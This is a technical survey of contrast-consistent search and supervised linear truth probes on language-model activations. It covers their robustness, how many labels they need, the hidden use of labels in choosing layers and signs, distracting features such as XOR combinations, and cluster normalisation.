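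CCS is less robust on GPT-J than on UnifiedQA. Roger added a short suffix after the answer and fitted the probes to the activation at the new last token. He reasoned that if CCS finds the truth of a statement, it should do so at more than one position in the text. On GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference. But when he added "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:", the accuracy of CCS at the last layer fell sharply, while that of logistic regression did not. Using the activation from eight layers earlier made CCS more accurate again. None of the suffixes affected CCS on UnifiedQA.

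Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J may build up abstract information about the text in its middle layers and then drop whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. After "Yes" or "No", whether the answer was right may still matter for what comes next, but after "Mark for this question:" the immediate task is to produce a mark. UnifiedQA's encoder would avoid this problem because its last layer feeds a decoder that still has to produce the answer.

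This can't fully explain the result, because logistic regression still finds the correct answer at GPT-J's last layer. Roger says he doesn't know why. The suffix may leave the information in place but add larger variation from other sources. CCS tends to find directions with high variance, so it might pick up that variation instead, while logistic regression can use the labels to find a weak signal. The choice of layer also doesn't explain GPT-J's large gap in the original comparison, because without a suffix CCS did about equally well at the last layer and eight layers earlier.

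Bashkansky and colleagues also studied why CCS does poorly on left-to-right models and report improving its performance. They added an early-exit baseline, which reads the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. This is a fairer comparison when CCS also uses an intermediate layer.

In Schouten and Bloem's results on Llama-2-7b, the better token to read depends on the dataset. Reading the full stop instead of the answer word lowers the average accuracy from 100% to 91% on number comparisons and from 59% to 48% on COPA. On SNLI, it raises the average from 71% to 85% and more than halves the spread between starting points.

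With labels, one can choose a layer and token by trying several and keeping the most accurate. Someone using CCS without labels can't do this, and published results often don't reflect that difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of CCS varied significantly between layers, and it reports accuracy for the best layer and the better sign. In a model with 32 layers, this means choosing among 64 possible results, which uses up to six bits of information from the test labels. *OpenHalDet* is stricter and uses the last available layer by default, but Roger found CCS least robust at that layer on GPT-J.

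### Has the gap narrowed on newer models?

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) compare several probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the layer 12 activation at the last token of each statement. They chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the variation within each group. Their data are mostly simple statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, each in a plain and a negated version. For CCS, the two versions of a statement form the contrast pair.

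The probes were trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and this was repeated 20 times with different samples of the training data. Logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy, the difference in means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. The accuracy of CCS also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 0.7 for logistic regression and 0.4 for the difference in means.

The accuracy of supervised probes can vary widely too. When Bürger and colleagues trained logistic regression on all six topics and tested it on statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across training samples. The low variation in the main experiment is therefore partly due to how similar the training and test statements were.

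The table shows this result alongside the two earlier comparisons. The last column is the error rate of CCS divided by that of the supervised probe.

| Comparison | CCS (%) | Supervised (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, five models, 2022 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| Fry and colleagues, three models, 2023 | 71 | 87 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Bürger and colleagues, one model, 2024 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 9.8 | 2.8 |

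There is no good evidence that the gap between CCS and the supervised probe has narrowed. The gap in percentage points is smallest in the most recent of the three comparisons, but the supervised probe makes so few mistakes there that CCS makes almost three times as many, a worse ratio than in 2022. That comparison also used statements that were much easier than the questions in the earlier two, although testing on a new topic made the task harder. Showing that the gap had narrowed would require running both methods on old and new models with the same questions.

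More recent work often measures CCS against other label-free methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces one called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the language model can predict from one another. Its accuracy was well above that of CCS on all three datasets, even though CCS had the benefit of the best layer and the better sign:

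| Dataset | CCS (%) | ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca (comparisons of chatbot responses) | 53.0 | 68.0 |

ICM works with the model's predictions instead of its activations, so these results don't measure the gap to a supervised linear probe, but they show that CCS is no longer the best way to get answers without labels. The individual numbers call for some caution, because results on the same dataset can differ quite a lot between set-ups. For example, *CCS on compound sentences* reports 76% for CCS on answers from TruthfulQA, 13 points higher than in this table.

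*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that results on standard datasets overstate how well both label-free methods and probes trained on labels from easier tasks work. These datasets often have equal numbers of true and false examples, no feature more prominent than truth, and only questions to which the model can give a definite answer. Real tasks that people can't label may lack all three properties.

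Anyone who has labels for a dataset has less need for CCS, so a probe trained on labelled examples of an easier task is a more realistic comparison than one trained on the same dataset. Canavan and colleagues trained such a probe on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.67, while CCS reached about 0.75 when it could train on a balanced set of unlabelled command sequences. On the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe reached 0.87. Whether labels from another task are more useful than unlabelled examples of the target task may therefore depend on the model.

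## How much data each method needs

Labelled statements usually take more work to produce than the unlabelled contrast pairs that CCS uses. Someone who knows the answer has to supply each label, while a short program can turn any list of yes-no questions into contrast pairs. But published CCS results also depend on labels outside the training set, which researchers used to choose the sign, the layer or the prompt, so a fair comparison has to count those labels too.

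No published experiment seems to compare the accuracy of CCS and a supervised probe across the same range of training sizes on the same activations. Mallen and colleagues trained both kinds of probe, but only with 4,000 examples, or as many as the dataset had if it had fewer. The evidence on smaller samples comes from separate experiments with different models and data.

### CCS with very few pairs

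Burns and colleagues trained CCS on k contrast pairs, with k = 1, 2, 4 and so on. For each k, they averaged accuracy over 32 random samples of pairs. They trained on a single wording of the questions per model and dataset, rather than on every wording as in their main experiments, but still tested the probe on all wordings.

CCS was more accurate with more contrast pairs, but it often did well with few and sometimes with only one. Single-pair results varied a lot between datasets. Burns and colleagues conclude that CCS's accuracy doesn't depend on a large amount of unlabelled data, and that the direction it learns may be relatively easy to find.

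One reason to be careful with the single-pair result is that centring also needs data. If the training set has only one "Yes" text, the average "Yes" activation is that text's own activation, and subtracting it leaves zero. Training on zeros cannot change the direction of w, which would stay random. For the pair to have any effect, the averages must come from a larger set of questions, though these need no labels.

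Untrained probes also score well above 50% when researchers choose the sign that gives higher accuracy, so a good result from CCS trained on one contrast pair may mostly reflect how prominent truth is in the activations. That would be evidence that truth is easy to find, but not that CCS learned much from the pair.

Burns and colleagues chose the wording on which the model's zero-shot answers were most accurate, which they could only measure with labels. A wording that helps the model answer correctly may well also make true and false statements easier to separate in its activations. Someone without labels would have to choose a wording without knowing its accuracy, and might need more contrast pairs to do as well.

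### Learning curves for labelled probes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the most detailed learning curves for supervised truth probes. Its dataset contains over a million short statements built from a public database of facts. Each true statement, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", is paired with a false one that differs only in the answer. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party. The test set contains only relations absent from training, so a probe can't score well by learning, for example, which cities tend to be correct birthplaces.

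Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels, using 20 base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Their simpler probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. They measure its error as 1 − AUROC, which starts at 0.5 for a probe that guesses and falls towards a floor that depends on the model. For the Qwen2.5 family, they describe the share of this fall that is still missing after D labels as

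1 / (1 + (D/D₀)^0.61).

D₀ is the number of labels at which the error has fallen halfway. The last column of the table follows from the same formula.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Weights in the probe | Labels for half of the fall | Labels for 90% of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 896 | 1,788 | 66,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,536 | 395 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 127 | 4,700 |
| 7 | 3,584 | 99 | 3,600 |
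| 14 | 5,120 | 65 | 2,400 |
| 32 | 5,120 | 63 | 2,300 |
| 72 | 8,192 | 15 | 550 |

A supervised probe needs fewer labels as the model grows, even though it has more weights to fit, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data it needs. A likely explanation is that larger models separate true statements from false ones more clearly.

The exponent of 0.61 makes the curve flatten slowly. Going from 50% to 90% of the fall takes about 37 times as many labels, compared with nine times if the exponent were 1. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, another family of models, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 with 1,000 labels and 0.89 with a million. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 0.85 and 0.93. A few hundred or a thousand labels give a useful probe, and a thousand times as many roughly halve its error.

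Models trained to follow instructions need fewer labels. With 1,000 labels, the instruction-trained versions of the smaller OLMo-3 model gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.79 without that training. For the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei's fit puts the half-way point below 32 labels at every size. These estimates are below the smallest training set they tried, so the exact figures are extrapolations.

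More elaborate probes need more labels. Wu and Wei's second probe reads every layer at every token and has 100,352 weights on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its half-way point is 2,132 labels, about 20 times that of the simpler probe. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it did not outperform the simpler probe until it had about 9,100 labels.

Ten labels per dataset are enough in some settings. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained truthfulness probes on many datasets at once and found that 10 examples from each gave about the same performance as 800. This suggests that linear probes don't need much data, although a probe trained on 30 datasets would still see 300 labels.

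The number of kinds of data may matter more than the number of examples of each kind. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tested this with three concepts other than truth: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained the probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models. Half of the improvement took a median of 22 examples for each of the first two concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

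When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on a single kind of conversation, the median number of examples needed was between 7 and 11 for all three concepts, so instruction-following was no harder to learn than the others. But probes for instruction-following transferred less well to other kinds of conversation, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations, so they needed examples of nearly every kind. The concepts ranked in the same order on conversations from real datasets.

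If truth behaves like these concepts, the number of labels a truth probe needs depends on how much labels for one kind of statement help it classify other kinds. This would fit the truth results, since ten examples per dataset are plenty when there are many datasets, while probes tested on unseen relations keep improving as many more labels are added. This is a conjecture, because Checkervarty didn't test truth and used a different type of probe.

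### A toy comparison

There is no matched experiment, but a toy model can show what labels add when both methods use the same contrast pairs. It compares the difference in means with CRC-TPC, the label-free method that takes the top principal component of the differences within pairs. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real language model.

Suppose activations have 4,096 numbers, and the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations of a pair is

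d = sΔ + noise.

Here s is 1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and Δ is the truth direction, with a squared length of 16. The noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), with variance 2 in each coordinate, as it would be if each of the two activations had noise of variance 1.

With labels, one can multiply each difference by its s and take the average. This gives Δ plus noise that shrinks to a variance of 2/n per coordinate after n pairs. Added up over all coordinates, the noise has a squared length of about 4,096 × 2/n = 8,192/n. The squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore about

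16 / (16 + 8,192/n).

A perfect estimate would give 1.

Without labels, the signs s are unknown, and the top principal component has to find Δ from the extra variance along it. Statisticians call this set-up, one strong direction in otherwise even noise, a spiked covariance model. When the dimension and the number of pairs are both large, the squared cosine for the top component is approximately the value above multiplied by

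1 − 64/n.

This holds for n above 64. Below that, the squared cosine tends to zero, and the top component contains essentially no information about Δ. This threshold, called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, is sharp only in the limit of large dimensions. In a finite sample the change is gradual, so 50 pairs would still provide a little information about Δ.

The table also gives the accuracy of each direction on new pairs, assuming CRC-TPC has the correct sign. A perfect estimate of Δ would give 99.8% accuracy.

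| Pairs | Squared cosine, labels | Squared cosine, no labels | Accuracy, labels (%) | Accuracy, no labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 87 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 93 | 89 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 98 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 99 | 99 |

Labels help a lot with 100 pairs but hardly at all with 1,000. About 32 labelled pairs are as useful as 100 unlabelled ones, and about 832 are as useful as 1,000. Both probes also become accurate well before their directions align with Δ. At 1,000 pairs, both are 99% accurate, but their directions are still more than 35 degrees from Δ.

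Signal strength matters more without labels. Let ρ be the squared length of Δ divided by the noise variance, which is 8 here. The labelled probe needs 4,096/ρ pairs, or 512, to reach a squared cosine of one half. The threshold for the top component is 4,096/ρ² pairs, or 64. Halving ρ to 4 would double the number of labelled pairs needed to 1,024 and quadruple the label-free threshold to 256. At ρ = 1, both numbers are 4,096.

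Real activations aren't isotropic. A few directions usually account for much of the variance, which can help a label-free probe. If the noise filled only 50 directions instead of 4,096, the formula would put the threshold at 50/64, which is less than one pair. The formula isn't reliable for such small numbers, but it suggests how CCS could sometimes do well with very little data.

Uneven variance can also make the label-free method fail completely. Suppose the pairs differ in some unrelated property, which adds +δ to half of the differences and −δ to the other half, independently of the correct answer. Let δ be perpendicular to Δ and have a squared length of 25. The variance along δ is then larger than the variance along Δ, so as the number of pairs grows, the top principal component moves towards δ and its accuracy at identifying the correct answer approaches 50%. The labelled average hardly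 changes, because the positive and negative copies of δ nearly cancel out.

None of this applies directly to CCS, which has a different loss, but CCS can also overfit its training pairs when the sample is small.

### Counting the hidden labels

Even when researchers train a probe without labels, they still have to choose its sign and layer, and they usually have labels available when they do. The table shows how they made these choices for the CCS probes in three papers.

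| Paper | Sign | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Higher accuracy on the test set | Last layer, without labels |
| Mallen and colleagues | Labelled validation questions | AUROC on labelled validation questions |
| Canavan and colleagues | Higher AUROC | Best CCS result on GSM8K |

Choosing the sign uses only one bit of information, but obtaining that bit can take more than one label, because the probe is sometimes wrong. One simple method is to check the probe on a few labelled questions and reverse its sign if it gets most of them wrong. For a probe that is 70% accurate with the right sign, a vote over five labels picks the wrong sign if the probe errs on at least three of the five questions. The probability of this is

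10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16.

The table gives the same probability for other probes and numbers of labels.

| Accuracy with the right sign | 5 labels | 11 labels | 21 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| 70% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

The less accurate a probe is, the more labels it takes to choose its sign. The wrong sign turns a 70% accurate probe into a 30% accurate one. Still, a dozen labels may be more useful for choosing the sign than for training a supervised probe. In the toy model without the unrelated property, the difference in means from 11 labelled pairs is only about 66% accurate. CRC-TPC with 100 unlabelled pairs is 75% accurate with the right sign, which 11 labels would identify about 97% of the time.

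Choosing a layer takes many more labels. Suppose a probe is 75% accurate at one layer and 70% at another. If the two probes make independent mistakes, the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 640 labelled questions. Probes on the same model tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers this number, but a typical model has dozens of layers to compare, which raises it. With several hundred labels, one could train a supervised probe instead. In Wu and Wei's curves, several hundred labels is well past the half-way point for every Qwen2.5 model with at least three billion parameters.

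Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they choose the first layer with at least 0.88. They prefer early layers because they found that middle layers generalise better than later ones. This method still needs labelled validation questions, but these can be questions that people can answer.

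Canavan and colleagues set out to test methods under realistic conditions, and their training rules exclude any information about the true labels. But they picked the layer where CCS did best on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and the sign with the higher AUROC. Both choices use labels and favour CCS, so where CCS performs badly in their tests, a lack of labels for setting it up probably isn't why.

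A CCS user could avoid needing labels for the new task to choose a layer by always using one about 70% of the way through the network. Wu and Wei found that, with 100,000 labels, the best layer for the simpler probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network in all seven Qwen2.5 models. Its error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's, with the largest gains in the two smallest models. These results come from supervised probes on one family of models, though, and the best layer for CCS may be different.

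Balancing a dataset also requires labels, because Burns and colleagues had to know the answers to balance theirs. Both the centring and the calibrated zero-shot answers benefit from this balance. Without labels, someone could balance the answers in expectation by reversing some questions at random, for example replacing "Is A larger than B?" with "Is B larger than A?", but this only works for questions that have a natural opposite.

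## When CCS finds a feature other than truth

Adding one meaningless word to each film review can bring the accuracy of CCS down to 50%. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the first of four experiments. In each experiment, they changed only the text around a question and checked what the probes tracked. They mainly used Chinchilla, but also T5 and T5-FLAN, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. They compared CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means with logistic regression on labelled pairs.

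### A random word after each review

The two texts in each contrast pair contained the same review and the sentence "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest, so both texts in a pair got the same word.

All three label-free methods classified the reviews accurately without the added words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were included. CRC-TPC and k-means predicted the added word instead. The CCS runs differed only in their starting point, yet they split into two groups, and in a substantial number of runs the probe predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

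Logistic regression still worked well, which suggests that the activations encoded the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well even if the activations don't encode sentiment. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, because it repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with separate test reviews. Logistic regression was 94% accurate, compared with 53% for CCS and 51% for CRC-TPC.

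The random word isn't always the most prominent feature. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations. CRC-TPC and k-means did well there, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN was less affected by the random word than the other models were, although some of its CCS probes also found it.

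### Why the word does not cancel out

This result is puzzling because both texts of a pair end in the same word, which should cancel out of their difference like the digit in the earlier example. A probe that only detected "Banana" would also give both texts a probability near 1, or both a probability near 0, for a CCS loss of about 1 per pair, four times the loss from always answering 0.5.

The probe must instead use the combination of the added word and the answer word. It can give a high probability to texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive or (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here the conditions are that the answer word is "negative" and that the added word is "Banana".

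In the toy example below, the first number in each activation reflects the answer word, the second reflects the added word, and the third reflects their combination.

| Text ends in | Activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (10, 5, 1) | (0, 5, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (−10, 5, −1) | (0, 5, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (10, −5, −1) | (0, −5, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−10, −5, 1) | (0, −5, 1) |

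Centring removes the answer word but leaves the combination, because the combination averages zero within each group. The difference within each pair is then (0, 0, 2) for "Banana" and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed". The added word itself cancels out, but a probe that reads the third number gives the two texts in each pair opposite scores and sorts the questions by their added word.

### The dispute over exclusive-or features

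This explanation works only if the model encodes the combination along its own direction. If the model only encodes the two words separately, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. Samuel Marks, of Marks and Tegmark, doubted on the Alignment Forum that models encode such combinations. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, replied that they may do it quite widely. If a model encodes two features and their XOR, its later layers can linearly read any yes/no function of the two.

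Marks objected that encoding every combination of features would take enormous capacity, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Marks also argued that linear probes would then transfer very badly. Suppose the training texts for a truth probe never mention geography. Truth and "truth XOR geography" then have the same value in every training text, and if both are equally prominent, the probe will use them equally. On texts about geography the two have opposite values, so they cancel out and accuracy falls to 50%. Real probes often transfer much better than that.

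Marks then ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) supported Shah. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of plain and negated city statements and trained probes with labels on activations from Llama-2-13B. A probe could predict almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. The probe still worked after he centred the plain and negated statements separately. When he shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75% accuracy that is possible without a separate direction for this combination, so the result isn't just an accident of the network's size.

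The discussion then moved to why models encode such combinations. One commenter suggested interference, in which the parts of a network that process two features overlap, so the vector for one feature changes slightly when the other is present, and a probe can detect the change. Another suggested that early layers compute many combinations before it is clear which will be useful. Shah expected some combinations to be useful and others to be incidental.

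Marks and Shah both thought that most XOR directions are less prominent than the features they combine, which would explain why labelled probes often transfer well. They disagreed about how new the problem is. Marks saw no practical way to balance a dataset against arbitrary combinations of features, while Shah considered this an ordinary case of spurious correlation. Shah said he would nearly always use contrast pairs with labels, because he saw no great reason to expect label-free methods to work better.

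A weak XOR direction can matter more for CCS than for other probes, because contrast pairs and centring remove much of what would otherwise be more prominent. What remains includes combinations of other features with the answer word, and truth is itself one of these combinations. So a linear probe can't express every irrelevant property, but it can apparently express more of them than their usefulness to the model would suggest.

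### A character's opinion

In Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment, the added feature was an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the text ended with "I think it is" and then "positive" or "negative".

The label-free methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. One mention of the opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, while T5-FLAN needed several. The problem appeared at every tested layer of Chinchilla. Unlike with the random words, the CCS runs on Chinchilla did not split into two groups.

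Farquhar and colleagues point out that the CCS probe may simply detect whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" match. That would produce the same results even if the model had no representation of what Alice believes.

Their third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed her choosing the topics of three short texts. In the modified version she gave wrong answers for companies, with the explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company". The probes then had to classify new texts, half of which were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the other topics, to prevent a sign reversal from hiding the effect.

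Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on everything else. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic, and all methods were accurate on T5-FLAN. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models, where CCS was highly accurate. There is therefore much better evidence that CCS can follow an explicit opinion than an implied one.

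Even the effect of explicit opinions varies. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on the reviews that included Alice's opinion, but few of the probes had learned that opinion. So low accuracy on the intended task doesn't by itself show that a probe has found the planted feature.

### The wording of the prompt

The fourth experiment added no feature for the probes to find. Farquhar and colleagues used three prompts to ask Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true. The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and a request to judge it. The "literal" prompt added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt presented this instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was lower with the default prompt, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means.

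Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. Laurito and colleagues compared three prompts on CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims, using Mistral-7B. Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, was 81% accurate under all three. CRC-TPC rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with either alternative, and CCS rose from 66% to 73% with the literal prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. If the instruction had changed how well the model evaluates the answer, logistic regression should have improved too, so the instruction seems to have made truth more prominent. Someone without labels couldn't measure which prompt gives the best accuracy.

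### Sentiment in COPA

Nobody added a distracting feature to COPA, the dataset of causes and effects on which CCS is usually close to chance. Each text gives a premise and two choices and ends in "choice 1" or "choice 2". Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions whose two texts had the most strongly opposed scores along the leading contrast direction in Llama-2-7b:

| Premise | Choice with the higher score | Choice with the lower score |
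|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. (3.2) | His guests were gracious. (−2.3) |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him. (2.3) | I smiled at him. (−2.9) |
| The scientist conducted an experiment. | She fabricated her data. (3.9) | She validated her theory. (−2.9) |

The more unpleasant choice gets the higher score, whether or not it is more plausible. When the choices differ little in sentiment, as with a car accelerating or its door opening after someone pushes the gas pedal, both scores are close to zero. The pattern is clear, but the interpretation is informal because Schouten and Bloem identified the feature by reading examples rather than by measuring how well the direction predicts sentiment.

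The model encodes some information about the right answer, since the second direction predicts it with 70% accuracy, but sentiment is the stronger contrast. This case is more worrying in practice than "Banana" because the distracting feature was already in an ordinary dataset.

### Distracting features in newer models

Canavan and colleagues designed tests for three conditions they expect in real use: features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions without a factual answer. Using base versions of Llama 3.1, they tested CCS, CRC-TPC (which they call PCA), an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled number comparisons, a supervised probe trained on the task itself, and several ways of prompting the model for an answer.

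To test distracting features, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K mathematics problem and asked whether the first was more correct. In one version, the prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed most by less than 2. CCS and its alternatives can therefore ignore some irrelevant features, but the professor's answer was apparently too prominent.

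Two other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was about political leaning, the predictions matched the political leaning labels better. When it was about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, the predictions of nearly all the label-free and easy-to-hard methods matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the question was about sexual explicitness.

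Politics affects the easy-to-hard probe, even though the probe never trains on political statements, because a slight overlap between its direction and a prominent feature is enough. Suppose truth shifts the activations by 1 along one direction and political leaning shifts them by 5 along a perpendicular one. A probe with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the truth direction and 0.4 to the political direction gets 0.9 from truth and 2 from politics, so politics determines the sign of its score. A supervised probe trained on the task can learn to avoid that overlap.

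### Unbalanced training sets

Centring removes some information about truth when most claims in the training set are true, or most are false. If every claim is false, the true texts are exactly those that call their claim false, so subtracting each group's mean should remove information about truth along with the answer word.

More generally, let q be the share of correct claims, and suppose truth adds +t to the activation of a true text and −t to that of a false one. Among the texts that call their claim true, the mean contains (2q − 1)t. After centring, correct claims are left with 2(1 − q)t and incorrect ones with −2qt. The variance along the truth direction is then 4q(1 − q) times its value in a balanced set:

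| Share of correct claims | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% |

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct training solutions on GSM8K. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When all were wrong, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers.

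The calculation assumes that the model represents all wrong solutions as equally wrong. Centring removes only their average, so if some errors are much more obvious than others, the remaining variation could still lie along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less in this way, which would explain the asymmetry, but the experiment didn't test this conjecture.

The other unbalanced task was detecting malware in sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This probe doesn't use the training set, so the imbalance cannot affect it.

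These AUROCs may not measure malware detection alone. A weaker language model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's commands.

### Questions without a factual answer

A useful probe should be confident about questions the model can answer and uncertain about the rest. To test this on the 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect solutions low, and opinions in between.

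They measured relative confidence as

R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for the scores on the political claims, and μ for their averages. R is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average GSM8K score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It approaches 0 if the probe mainly separates mathematics from politics.

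Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method had an R of 0.6 or more. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, an R of 0.6 means that the political scores have two-thirds the variance of the mathematical scores. CCS failed differently, separating the examples by the dataset they came from. The supervised probe behaved as intended, but its training labels identified the political claims and set their target probability to 0.5.

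The CCS loss discourages this kind of uncertainty because it rewards confident, opposite probabilities even when neither answer is correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two may have led some methods to sort examples by source.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has three steps:

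1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs into clusters with similar averages.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" texts separately.

Averaging the two texts in a pair should cancel whatever is opposite in them, including truth, and keep what they share, such as "Banana". In the toy example, the averages are (0, 5, 0) for "Banana" and (0, −5, 0) for "Shed", so the pairs form two clusters. Within the "Banana" cluster, the third number is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so centring these two groups separately reduces it to zero. Truth remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

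The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B in per cent, with ordinary centring before the arrow and cluster normalisation after it.

| Experiment | CCS | CRC-TPC | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's explicit opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
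| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the accuracy lost to the random words and, for CCS, to Alice's opinion. It doesn't help with the choice of prompt, where there is no separate feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues stress that the method cannot distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character.

The method can also remove truth by accident, because it allows clusters of as few as five questions. If all five have the same answer, centring removes truth from that cluster completely. With balanced, independent answers, this happens to one in 16 clusters of that size.

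Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve results on the GSM8K problems with a professor's opinion. One possible reason is that the professor gave a different number for each problem. "Banana" and "Shed" divide the averaged activations into clear clusters, but the activations may not have separated as clearly by whether the professor's number matched the first or the second solution.

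### Ensembles and easy labels

Another approach combines many probes in the hope that some track truth. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, and weighted them in one of two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses the sign of any that disagrees with the current ensemble on most examples. Easy-to-hard weighting gives more weight to probes that do well on labelled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

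They also trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the task and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. The CCS loss should find features that are prominent in the task, while the labels for the easy comparisons should exclude those unrelated to truth. The labels should also help determine which direction of the probe corresponds to "true".

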